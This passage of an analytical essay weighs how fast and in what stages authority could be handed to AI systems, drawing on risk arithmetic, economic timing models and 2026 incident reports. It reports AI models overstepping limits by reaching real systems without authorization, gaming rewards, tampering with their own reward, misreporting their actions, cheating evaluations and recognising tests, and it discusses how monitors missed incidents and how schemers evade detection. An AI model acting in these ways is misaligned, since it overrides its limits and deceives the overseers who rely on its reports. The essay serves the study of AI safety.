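If five AI systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires all five to fail, the risk is 0.05^5, or about one in three million. If any one failure is enough, the risk is about 23 percent, more than four times the 5 percent risk from a single system with the same flaws and complete authority.

The systems would probably not fail independently. Suppose a fifth of each system's risk, or one percentage point, comes from a cause that would make all five fail together, such as a flaw in a training method they share. To keep each system's total at 5 percent, its separate risk must be about 4.04 percent. The chance that at least one fails is then

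1 − 0.99 × 0.9596^5, or about 19 percent,

and the chance that all five fail is about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the shared cause. The table adds larger shared causes and a case in which any two failures are enough.

| Share of each system's risk from a common cause | Any one failure is enough | Any two are enough | All five must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 2.3% | practically 0% |
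| One fifth | 19% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| One half | 14% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| All of it | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Five copies of one model might share most of their risk, which would put them near the bottom of the table, where it matters little whether they are counted as one system or five. Correlation between failures lowers the overall risk when any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the failures tend to happen together, but it raises the risk when several failures are needed.

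The results differ most between the first two columns. If no system can cause a catastrophe alone, five are safer than one, even when two failures are enough and half the risk is shared. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether four working systems can stop the fifth. For five systems to be as safe as one, the other four would need to stop a lone failure about 87 percent of the time, assuming two independent failures always lead to catastrophe.

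The answer probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. A system that released an engineered pandemic might kill billions before the other four could respond, but a system trying to rule the world would have to defeat the others or win them over. A misaligned AI's bid for power, or a coup by its owners, therefore looks more like the right-hand side of the table. A project that expects takeover to be the main danger has a reason to want several independent systems, while one more worried about pandemics has a reason to give as few systems as possible access to the tools for making pathogens.

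Mistakes about values don't fit any of the columns. If each of the five systems controls a fifth of the world's resources and has a 5 percent chance of wasting its share, the expected loss is 5 percent of all resources, the same as with one system controlling everything. But a mistake by the single system would waste everything. With five systems, any loss would most likely be limited to one share, and the other systems could help repair the damage.

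The calculation also leaves out conflicts in which no system has turned harmful. Five systems form ten pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic conflict, the total risk from conflict would be nearly 10 percent, about twice the risk of a single system. To keep the total below 5 percent, the chance for each pair would have to be no more than about half a percent. But some of these conflicts could happen without AI, and a single system would prevent them only if the rival governments gave up their own systems and accepted its authority.

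## What does a staged handoff teach?

A staged handoff helps only if what the project learns from it lowers the step risk enough to make up for the extra time in danger.

Suppose that several governments let an AI run the network defenses of their hospitals, then of their power grids, and finally of their armed forces. After the first stage, they know something about how the AI behaves when its mistakes hurt people. They also know which safeguards worked, including whether the monitoring detected when the AI exceeded its instructions. And they can switch the AI off for a week and run the defenses themselves, to find out whether they can take the job back. Success on one of these points doesn't guarantee success on the others. The AI might behave well even though the monitoring would have missed any misbehavior, or the monitoring might work at a hospital where nobody can still do the AI's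 job.

A project that plans to hand over authority to AI all at once can also learn a lot beforehand from experiments and simulations. The benefit of staging is only what people learn from giving AI real authority that they would not have learned from those tests.

### The economic case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model in which society does best by adopting a risky technology gradually. Each sector of an economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses with probability *μ*. If it does, a disaster arrives at a rate of *λ* a year. Every sector using the new technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and each has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back to the old one.

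Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. With a *λ* of 5 percent, an initial *μ* of 20 percent falls to about 13 percent after ten years and 8 percent after twenty. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it once

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *k*)].

Here *O* and *N* are the qualities of the old and new technologies, *g* and *k* are their growth rates, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. The damage as a multiple of the sector's output is *δ*, which is at least 1 in the model's main case. The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on. Waiting is best while the right side is larger, so the least dangerous sectors switch first.

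In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half the sectors using the technology would be trapped, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster progress delays full adoption because being trapped with a more powerful technology does more damage. When the condition is solved with their numbers, the safest sector switches after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43 in the slower case, compared with about 9 and 59 years in the faster one. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead.

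The most important number for a handoff is *η*. If people could always take authority back, *η* would be zero, and they should grant authority as soon as the AI did the job better than they could. Gans (2024), another economist, also finds that much depends on reversibility. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, he argues that some harms are hard to assess without real deployment, so slowing down makes little sense if people can undo the deployment. If they can't, they may learn about the harm too late to act on it. Both models support early, reversible grants of authority and caution about the grant that people can't take back.

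However, Acemoglu and Lensman's model contains no danger that grows while society waits. Better technology can do more damage, but only to sectors that have adopted it. A sector that waits loses only some output. In the acute risk period, a rival's AI threatens people whether or not they have handed anything over. If a handoff would reduce that outside danger, the reduction belongs on the left side of the condition as a further gain from switching. If the danger were large or growing quickly, the best time to switch could come much sooner.

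In the model, society learns about the technology as time passes, and it would learn just as fast if no sector adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and they note that early adoption might teach society more or might increase the risk. Under this assumption, the model supports keeping a dangerous technology out of its most dangerous uses more than it supports learning by experiment.

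### What the incidents of 2026 taught

Some lessons have come only from real events. In four incidents, Claude models that Anthropic was testing for hacking skills gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It had found no warning of misbehavior this severe in its audits before release, and had never run a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and no legitimate solution.

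Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which models earn rewards for completing tasks. It used the time to build a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its partners to have each model probe a test environment for weaknesses before the real test begins, and to tell models not to use the internet instead of telling them they have no access.

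OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company estimated that its expanded monitoring would add about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company did not consider the new safeguards a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in specifically. It had also found signs that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

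The incidents also gave Anthropic records of real misbehavior to test its safeguards on. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the model was in a simulation. Fixing known weaknesses also didn't prevent new failures. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a later case in which an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company had to pause similar work again.

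Learning from a failure also requires finding it. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company found it only in August. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A project that expanded its AI's authority every month could have taken several more steps before it learned about the January failure.

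Some lessons came without harm to outsiders. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on one model after noticing that it was gaming its rewards, for example by adding excessive disclaimers to earn credit for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Later, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad.

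All of this is good evidence that developers learn from running AI systems, but weaker evidence for staging. Developers learned none of these lessons by deliberately granting an AI authority, so a project planning a one-time transfer could have learned them too. The pauses are also weak evidence about whether people can take authority back. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs and tests at considerable cost, but no hospital or power grid depended on them. Switching off an AI that was holding back a rival's AI would be much harder.

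### When the next model is worse

A handoff that lasts years will probably continue after the AI it began with has been replaced, and a new model can lack its predecessor's good traits. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model was more deceptive in internal tests, and that in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

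The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", a tendency to stop before a task is complete, and that Jain finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI plans to study what caused the decline. The case shows that a company will sometimes give up a product launch because of its test results. It also suggests that a project can't assume that trust in one model should extend to the next.

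If the project has to establish trust again with each new model, every upgrade loses it part of what it has learned. It could keep the same AI throughout the handoff, but its rivals' models would keep improving, and after a few years the old AI might no longer be able to stop them. A handoff short enough to finish with one model avoids this problem.

### Can AI systems do the learning?

The stages could be shorter if AI systems did more of the safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time from a set of ten that included deception, power seeking and flattering users by agreeing with them.

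Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's behavior and perfect behavior that the method closed, but a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

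For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labor, in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine them.

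Another experiment was closer to what a handoff would require, because a weaker AI had to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

These agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure, but a project would also want stages to reveal failures that nobody had thought to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only during work lasting days, which would make each experiment slow and let capabilities improve faster than alignment. Their monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than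 you think* (2026) argues that even if every agent were honest, alignment research may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, because it includes vague tasks that are hard to check. The project could then believe that its step risk was falling much faster than it was.

### Tests that AI systems recognize

An AI that recognizes a test may behave differently when it has real authority. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. Training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions reduced the rate of such actions in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

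More recent results suggest that a model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behavior worse. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done in reality. Mythos 5 also stated repeatedly during the original incident that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic doubts that this explains its behavior. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

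Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI then found that Astra completed an unauthorized simulated attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, and Sol in 6.3 percent. The two tests set different tasks, neither used OpenAI's normal safeguards, and AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have affected the results. If a project had seen only one of these tests, its conclusion about which model deserved more authority would have depended on which test it saw.

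The best argument for giving an AI real authority to learn how it behaves is that an AI that has defended a hospital's network for three months has much less reason to think it is in a simulation, and its record covers situations that no test designer imagined. An AI can still mistake a real setting for a simulation, though, as Mythos 5 did when it continued to describe the real internet as one for hours.

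### People lose practice

While people learn about the AI, they may be losing the skills they would need to replace it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, model how this happens. A person has skill *θ* and gives a share *p* of the work to an AI with skill *a*. All three numbers lie between 0 and 1. Skill and delegation change according to

d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*],

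d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

In the first equation, skill grows with the work people do themselves and decays with the work they hand over, and Δ sets the strength of the decay. In the second, people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, and *κ* sets how quickly they adjust. A person who delegates gets less practice, falls further behind the AI and so delegates more. The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

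The outcome depends on where the person starts. With an AI skill of 0.5, a Δ of 2 and a *κ* of 3, a beginner with a skill of 0.2 can become fully dependent after initially delegating as little as 7 percent of the work. A person as good as the AI can delegate up to a third. If both have a skill of 0.9, the limit is only about 5 percent. At any given level of human skill, a better AI lowers the share that is safe to delegate. It also keeps delegation beneficial for longer at first, so people may notice the problem late.

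The people in the model respond only to current performance and never practice for the sake of the future. The model also assumes that people could eventually outperform the AI by practicing, which wouldn't be true of a superhuman AI. But overseers only have to recognize when something is wrong and keep essential services running without the AI, not outperform it.

The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots relying on automation made errors about 55 percent of the time, even though they had the information to catch the mistake. It recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. In a staged handoff, such practice would also test whether people could still take authority back. But if people can do the job without serious harm for only a week, they would have only a week to repair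 or replace an AI they no longer trusted.

### Why the learning slows down

Yudkowsky's objection about the "first critical try" applies here too. No earlier stage reproduces the moment when AI systems could actually succeed in taking over, so a clean record may only mean that a scheming AI is waiting. The reply is that some schemers would make mistakes, and that AI systems can be dangerous without scheming. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI is scheming, and that a schemer would have a 50 percent chance of exposing itself during a stage. If the stage passes without exposure, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 11 percent. If a schemer would expose itself only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 19 percent. Recklessness and poor judgment should be easier to find, because an AI with those faults has no plan to hide them.

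Step risk will probably fall quickly at first and then level off, because frequent failures appear early and rare ones take longer to find. If an AI makes a particular mistake once in every hundred decisions, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing it within 300 decisions. For a mistake it makes once in every 100,000 decisions, reaching the same chance takes about 300,000 decisions. Failures that appear only when a takeover could succeed may never show up beforehand, however long the project waits.

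Suppose that half of the 20 percent risk comes from careless schemers, which have a 50 percent chance of exposing themselves at each stage, and half from patient ones that never do. The project replaces any schemer it catches with an AI as trustworthy as one that has passed the stage. The last column of the table gives the longest each stage could take before the delay added more risk than the stage removed, assuming an outside hazard rate of 6 percent a year that partial authority does not reduce.

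| Stage | Step risk after it | Longest worthwhile duration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.8% | 10 months |
| Second | 13.5% | 5 months |
| Third | 12.3% | 3 months |
| Fourth | 11.7% | 6 weeks |

The risk never falls below 11.1 percent, because nothing the project does reveals the patient schemers. With these numbers, a year-long first stage is too long, and the later stages have to be much shorter. Later stages would be worth more if every schemer were careless, and none of these stages would be worth any delay if they were all patient.

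A stage can be short and still informative if thousands of copies of an AI are working, because together they may make more decisions in a week than a human institution makes in years. But the project also has to examine those decisions before granting more authority. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and in this example only the first stage could last that long. Faster searches of an AI's records would therefore do more to shorten a handoff safely than a longer trial would.

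## How long a delay is worth its cost?

With an outside hazard of 6 percent a year, the first stage in the last example was worth at most ten months of delay. Other ways of weighing a delay against the safety it adds give answers from no delay to several decades. The answers differ mostly because people disagree about what they lose by waiting.

### Ordinary death as the cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, so in his models a year of delay leads to deaths even if nobody misuses AI. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

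His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching with a probability of failure *x* raises life expectancy when

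(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The limit is this high because the prize is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

A second model lets people choose the launch date. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *p*₀ the risk of launching today. Safety research reduces that risk at a continuous rate *r*, so a fall of 5 percent a year means an *r* of about 0.051. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

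(1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years if the launch happens after *t* years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the time lived after it, reduced by the chance of dying beforehand and the chance that the launch goes wrong. The best launch date is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

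| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% | 700 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 years |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. When safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. A lower initial risk also shortens the best delay. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only eight months.

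These dates also depend on what people value. If they value each year 3 percent less than the year before, the wait of 8.8 years grows to about 15, because the distant centuries they hope to gain count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the wait shrinks to just under six years. Bostrom also finds that people who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer, and that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

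### Arrive quickly, then pause

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the actual system instead of only its predecessors, and can use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress after AGI becomes available, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and very slow progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause before full deployment lasts months or a few years for a wide range of initial risks.

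An example using his earlier formula shows why. Suppose the risk halves during the first six months after AGI arrives and then falls by 10 percent a year. At that slower rate, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 19 percent. A system that starts with a 20 percent risk is down to 10 percent after six months, so the launch should happen then. One that starts at 50 percent is still at 25 percent, so waiting nearly three more years is worthwhile.

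If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do best to speed it up, because safety improves fastest in the months just after it arrives. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best launch date comes after 1.3 years.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The initial risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Every time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The first cut lowers the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. Passing the first test then lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and failing it raises the estimate to about 64 percent. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing.

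As in a staged handoff, people decide what to do after seeing each result, but they give the AI no authority between tests. The tests also rely on the assumption that more dangerous systems fail more often, which isn't true of a patient schemer.

All these versions treat the launch as a single event. Bostrom expects the main considerations to carry over to gradual deployment, but he doesn't model a period when AI systems have half the authority they need. He does allow that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading biological weapons, enabling drone swarms or starting a major war. When he doubles the death rate during the pause to represent this, the best pauses become only modestly shorter.

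Adding a larger danger, the 6 percent yearly hazard from earlier examples, to ordinary mortality in the simple timing model cuts the best wait of 9.4 years to about 14 months and the wait of 8.8 years to zero. These results assume that a successful launch ends the outside danger at once.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns that his dates depend on someone being able to set the launch date freely, and that in practice a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If it exempts national security, development may move into secret military projects. If it covers only some countries, the least cooperative of the others may continue development alone.

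A pause on training AI systems may leave chip production and research on algorithms running. When the pause ends, developers could suddenly build much more powerful systems, and society would not have had the chance to adapt to weaker ones. If the pause also postpones AI that could have protected people, they stay exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI, a concern close to the argument against staging.

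The harm from a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for precautions, because this requires no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a rival catches up. Such a pause would also be short, since any lead is only a few months and it is unclear who is ahead. A government moratorium could last longer but might push the work into the military, and a strictly enforced international ban could become permanent.

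A delay could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each time the launch date arrived, those in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Competition would usually prevent this, but a single dominant actor could postpone the launch forever. The last step of a staged handoff could be postponed in the same way if the project had already stopped its rivals and its leaders no longer felt any urgency.

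### What the person-affecting view leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticizes both what the paper counts and how it presents the result. He was shocked that a philosopher whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future would make the case for haste. Leaving those people out makes extinction look much less bad, because the only loss counted is the remaining lives of people already born.

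Bostrom acknowledges this limitation and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom regards this disclaimer as a way of avoiding responsibility, since readers may still take the paper as advice to hurry. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they leave for later.

His other objections concern what living people want. He expects most people would reject even a small chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he considers it unacceptably paternalistic to overrule them for the sake of their life expectancy. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he complains that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, but leaves out concern for people not yet born. Bostrom concludes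 that the wish to protect grandchildren by waiting and the wish to save grandparents by hurrying roughly cancel out.

Two calculations support the criticism about what the paper counts. The first starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of failure could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity so that the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years gets the same score as taking a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the killing monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it would probably leave no one to rebuild. The comparison isn't perfect, since people may also object to choosing victims or to such unequal results, but it shows how much average lifespan fails to capture.

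The second calculation uses the table row in which a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year. Launching after 8.8 years maximizes life expectancy but carries a 32 percent chance of extinction. Waiting 21 years lowers that chance to 17 percent and gives a life expectancy of about 704 years, still slightly more than an immediate launch would. People who care even moderately about humanity's survival, enough to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for it, could therefore nearly halve the risk.

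The demand for consent applies to any handoff, and Haggstrom does not estimate how long meeting it would take. A worldwide vote might take longer than the lead held by the project asking for it. A staged handoff would let people consent to giving AI a little authority at first and more later, but their consent would mean less if they could no longer take back the authority they had already given.

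### Humanity's survival as the cost

Bostrom notes that most earlier work looked at the choice from humanity's point of view. His 2003 paper showed that very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. From this point of view, deaths from ordinary causes hardly affect the timing, and the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else ends humanity first.

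The simplest such model gives the same condition for waiting as the earlier survival formula. If the step risk falls at a continuous rate *r* and the outside hazard is a constant *h*, the condition becomes

*s* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

A project should wait while its step risk *s* is above this level and make the transfer once *s* falls to it. In the table, the risk is assumed to start at 50 percent and fall by 10 percent a year.

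| Outside hazard a year | Step risk worth accepting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| 6% | 36% | 3 years |
| 12% | 53% | None |

The middle row almost matches the 9.4-year wait in the person-affecting model, because ordinary mortality in that model is 2.5 percent a year. The two models have nearly the same structure but count different deaths. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival and thinks the world is fairly safe should wait for decades. In an acute risk period with a 6 percent hazard, the same person should accept a one-in-three chance of disaster after waiting three years.

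These waits assume that safety work remains effective throughout. They also depend on whether humanity could recover from the outside dangers. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be an immense loss in the person-affecting models, but in this one it would hardly count if humanity recovered. A high risk of terrible but survivable attacks is therefore a weaker reason for a hasty transfer than the same risk of extinction, since a failed transfer could be permanent.

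### When going faster lowers the total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that moving faster can be safer. He suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build technology that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive, so they will pay more for safety. According to Bostrom's summary, faster growth can therefore improve the chance of long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raises near-term risk.

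When the danger depends on time, getting through the acute risk period twice as fast lowers the total risk only if it less than doubles the yearly hazard. Suppose the period would last ten years at a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, for a total risk of about 18 percent. Going twice as fast shortens it to five years. If haste raises the hazard rate to 3 percent, the total risk falls to 14 percent. If it raises the rate to 5 percent, the total risk grows to 22 percent.

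This favors moving a handoff quickly through the stages at which AI systems are dangerous but can't yet keep the peace. Moving quickly doesn't reduce step risk. If every new generation of AI brought a 2 percent chance of disaster when developers switched it on, ten generations would carry the same total risk whether they arrived over two years or ten. Aschenbrenner's mechanism also depends on society spending more on safety as it gets richer, which hurrying doesn't guarantee. A project that rushed until its lead ran out might have plenty of money but no time left to spend it on safety.

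His argument also assumes that the dangerous period eventually ends. Bostrom describes a model by the economist Charles Jones (2024) in which AI speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction for as long as people run it. In that model, reaching full AI authority sooner means facing the danger for longer, and the question becomes when to stop running the AI. The best stopping time depends heavily on how much people value becoming even richer, and people should tolerate much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

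### Spending a lead of a few months

A leading project may have to make this choice within months. In a post about that situation, Redwood Research says that fully deferring to AI systems in a rush is probably the best available strategy if there is no way to get more time, though it carries huge risks. It calls getting more time for safety work "highly preferable".

A project that defers to AI should use systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. Redwood Research expects smarter systems to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, and they would do more damage if someone stole or misused them. The systems the project defers to would still need good judgment about questions with no clear feedback. The post suggests a rough target of matching top human experts in safety research and strategy.

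More intelligent AI systems would finish the work after a handoff faster, but this may save little time overall. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handoff, and the work afterward would take human experts 20 months. AI systems working 20 times as fast would finish that work in a month, and systems working 500 times as fast would finish it in about a day. The whole process would take four months with the slower systems and just over three with the faster ones. This reasoning fails if the work afterward is much larger. If it would take people 20 years, the slower systems would take a year and the faster ones two weeks.

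The size of that job also limits how much people can supervise. Suppose managing the outside dangers would take human experts 25 years, and the project's lead is three months. The AI systems would have to get the work done 100 times as fast as people would. If people did just 1 percent of it themselves, for instance by checking the most important results, their share alone would use up the three months. They could do at most 0.2 percent of the work if the job would take human experts 125 years, and an eighth of it if the job would take them two.

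A staged handoff with careful human review therefore fits within a short lead only if the job is fairly small. Nobody has measured its size. Redwood Research imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, each doing the equivalent of a decade or two of human work.

### Dividing the lead

Lead time that a project spends on testing is time the AI systems won't have later to make their successors safe and deal with rivals. Redwood Research recommends spending most of the lead before deferring to the AI systems and leaving them the rest. In principle, a project should keep preparing until another week of preparation would help less than giving the AI systems another week, but Redwood doubts that anyone will know well how large either benefit is.

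In an invented example, a project has a six-month lead. If it deferred to its AI systems immediately, there would be a 40 percent chance that they were unfit for the job. Each month of preparation cuts that chance by a fifth. Systems that are fit still have a 10 percent chance of failing if they get one month of the lead, and each further month divides that chance by ten.

| Preparation | Time left for the AI systems | Chance of success |
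|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 79% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 83% |
| 5 months | 1 month | 78% |
| 5½ months | 2 weeks | 60% |

The best split gives the AI systems just under two months of the lead. Preparing for too long does more harm here than stopping early, because the AI systems can make such good use of the last weeks. A project that had waited too long might try to catch up by training a more capable model, but training would use up more of the lead, and the new model might be more likely to scheme.

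Only the 10 percent chance of failure with a month's lead is based on a published estimate. Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success at over 90 percent, but only if the handoff has started well. If a good start is 60 percent likely and a bad start always ends in disaster, the overall chance of success may be only a little above 54 percent.

The estimate also depends on how hard it is to keep AI systems safe as they get more capable. Redwood Research thinks the extra effort this takes could be negligible or more than ten times the effort of making them more capable. A project might need a three-month lead over its rivals to do this work but have only one month. The AI systems might then gain the other two months, for instance by negotiating with rivals or sabotaging them. They would have to keep gaining time at least as fast as they used it.

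### Delaying the handoff without slowing AI

A company can delay a handoff without delaying the development of AI. Redwood Research worries that a company may put off deferring to AI because it sounds frightening, while continuing to train stronger models because that feels normal. The company would then face the danger of more capable systems without getting their help on safety. Slowing the training as well would give it more time to prepare, so Redwood Research considers that kind of delay valuable.

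The best use of a delay depends on its length. With little time, Redwood Research would spend relatively more of it on the most capable AI that people can still make somewhat safe, much as the model of a brief pause suggests. With about ten years, it would slow development throughout, spend part of the time just below the level needed for deference, and leave some for the AI systems to use. With decades, people might stop development much sooner and pursue other options, such as enhancing human intelligence. Even a few years would make testing much easier than a few months would.

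The case for an early handoff also depends on who is in charge. A reckless company could ignore its AI systems' advice to slow down, which would waste much of the benefit. If its leaders wanted to seize power, handing over sooner might bring forward a coup.

None of these models directly compares a staged handoff with a one-time transfer, so the last column of the table is an inference from each model's assumptions.

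| Model | Cost of delay | Gain from delay | Handoff it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | Ordinary deaths | None, because the alternative is never launching | Immediate one-time transfer if the risk is below about 97% |
| Bostrom, choice of date | Ordinary deaths and later benefits | Steadily lower risk at launch | One-time transfer, usually within ten years |
| Bostrom, several phases | The same, possibly with a higher death rate | Rapid safety progress and test results once AGI exists | One-time transfer after a pause of months or a few years |
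| Survival of humanity | Extinction from outside dangers | Steadily lower step risk | Early transfer if the outside hazard is high, and decades of patience if it is very low |
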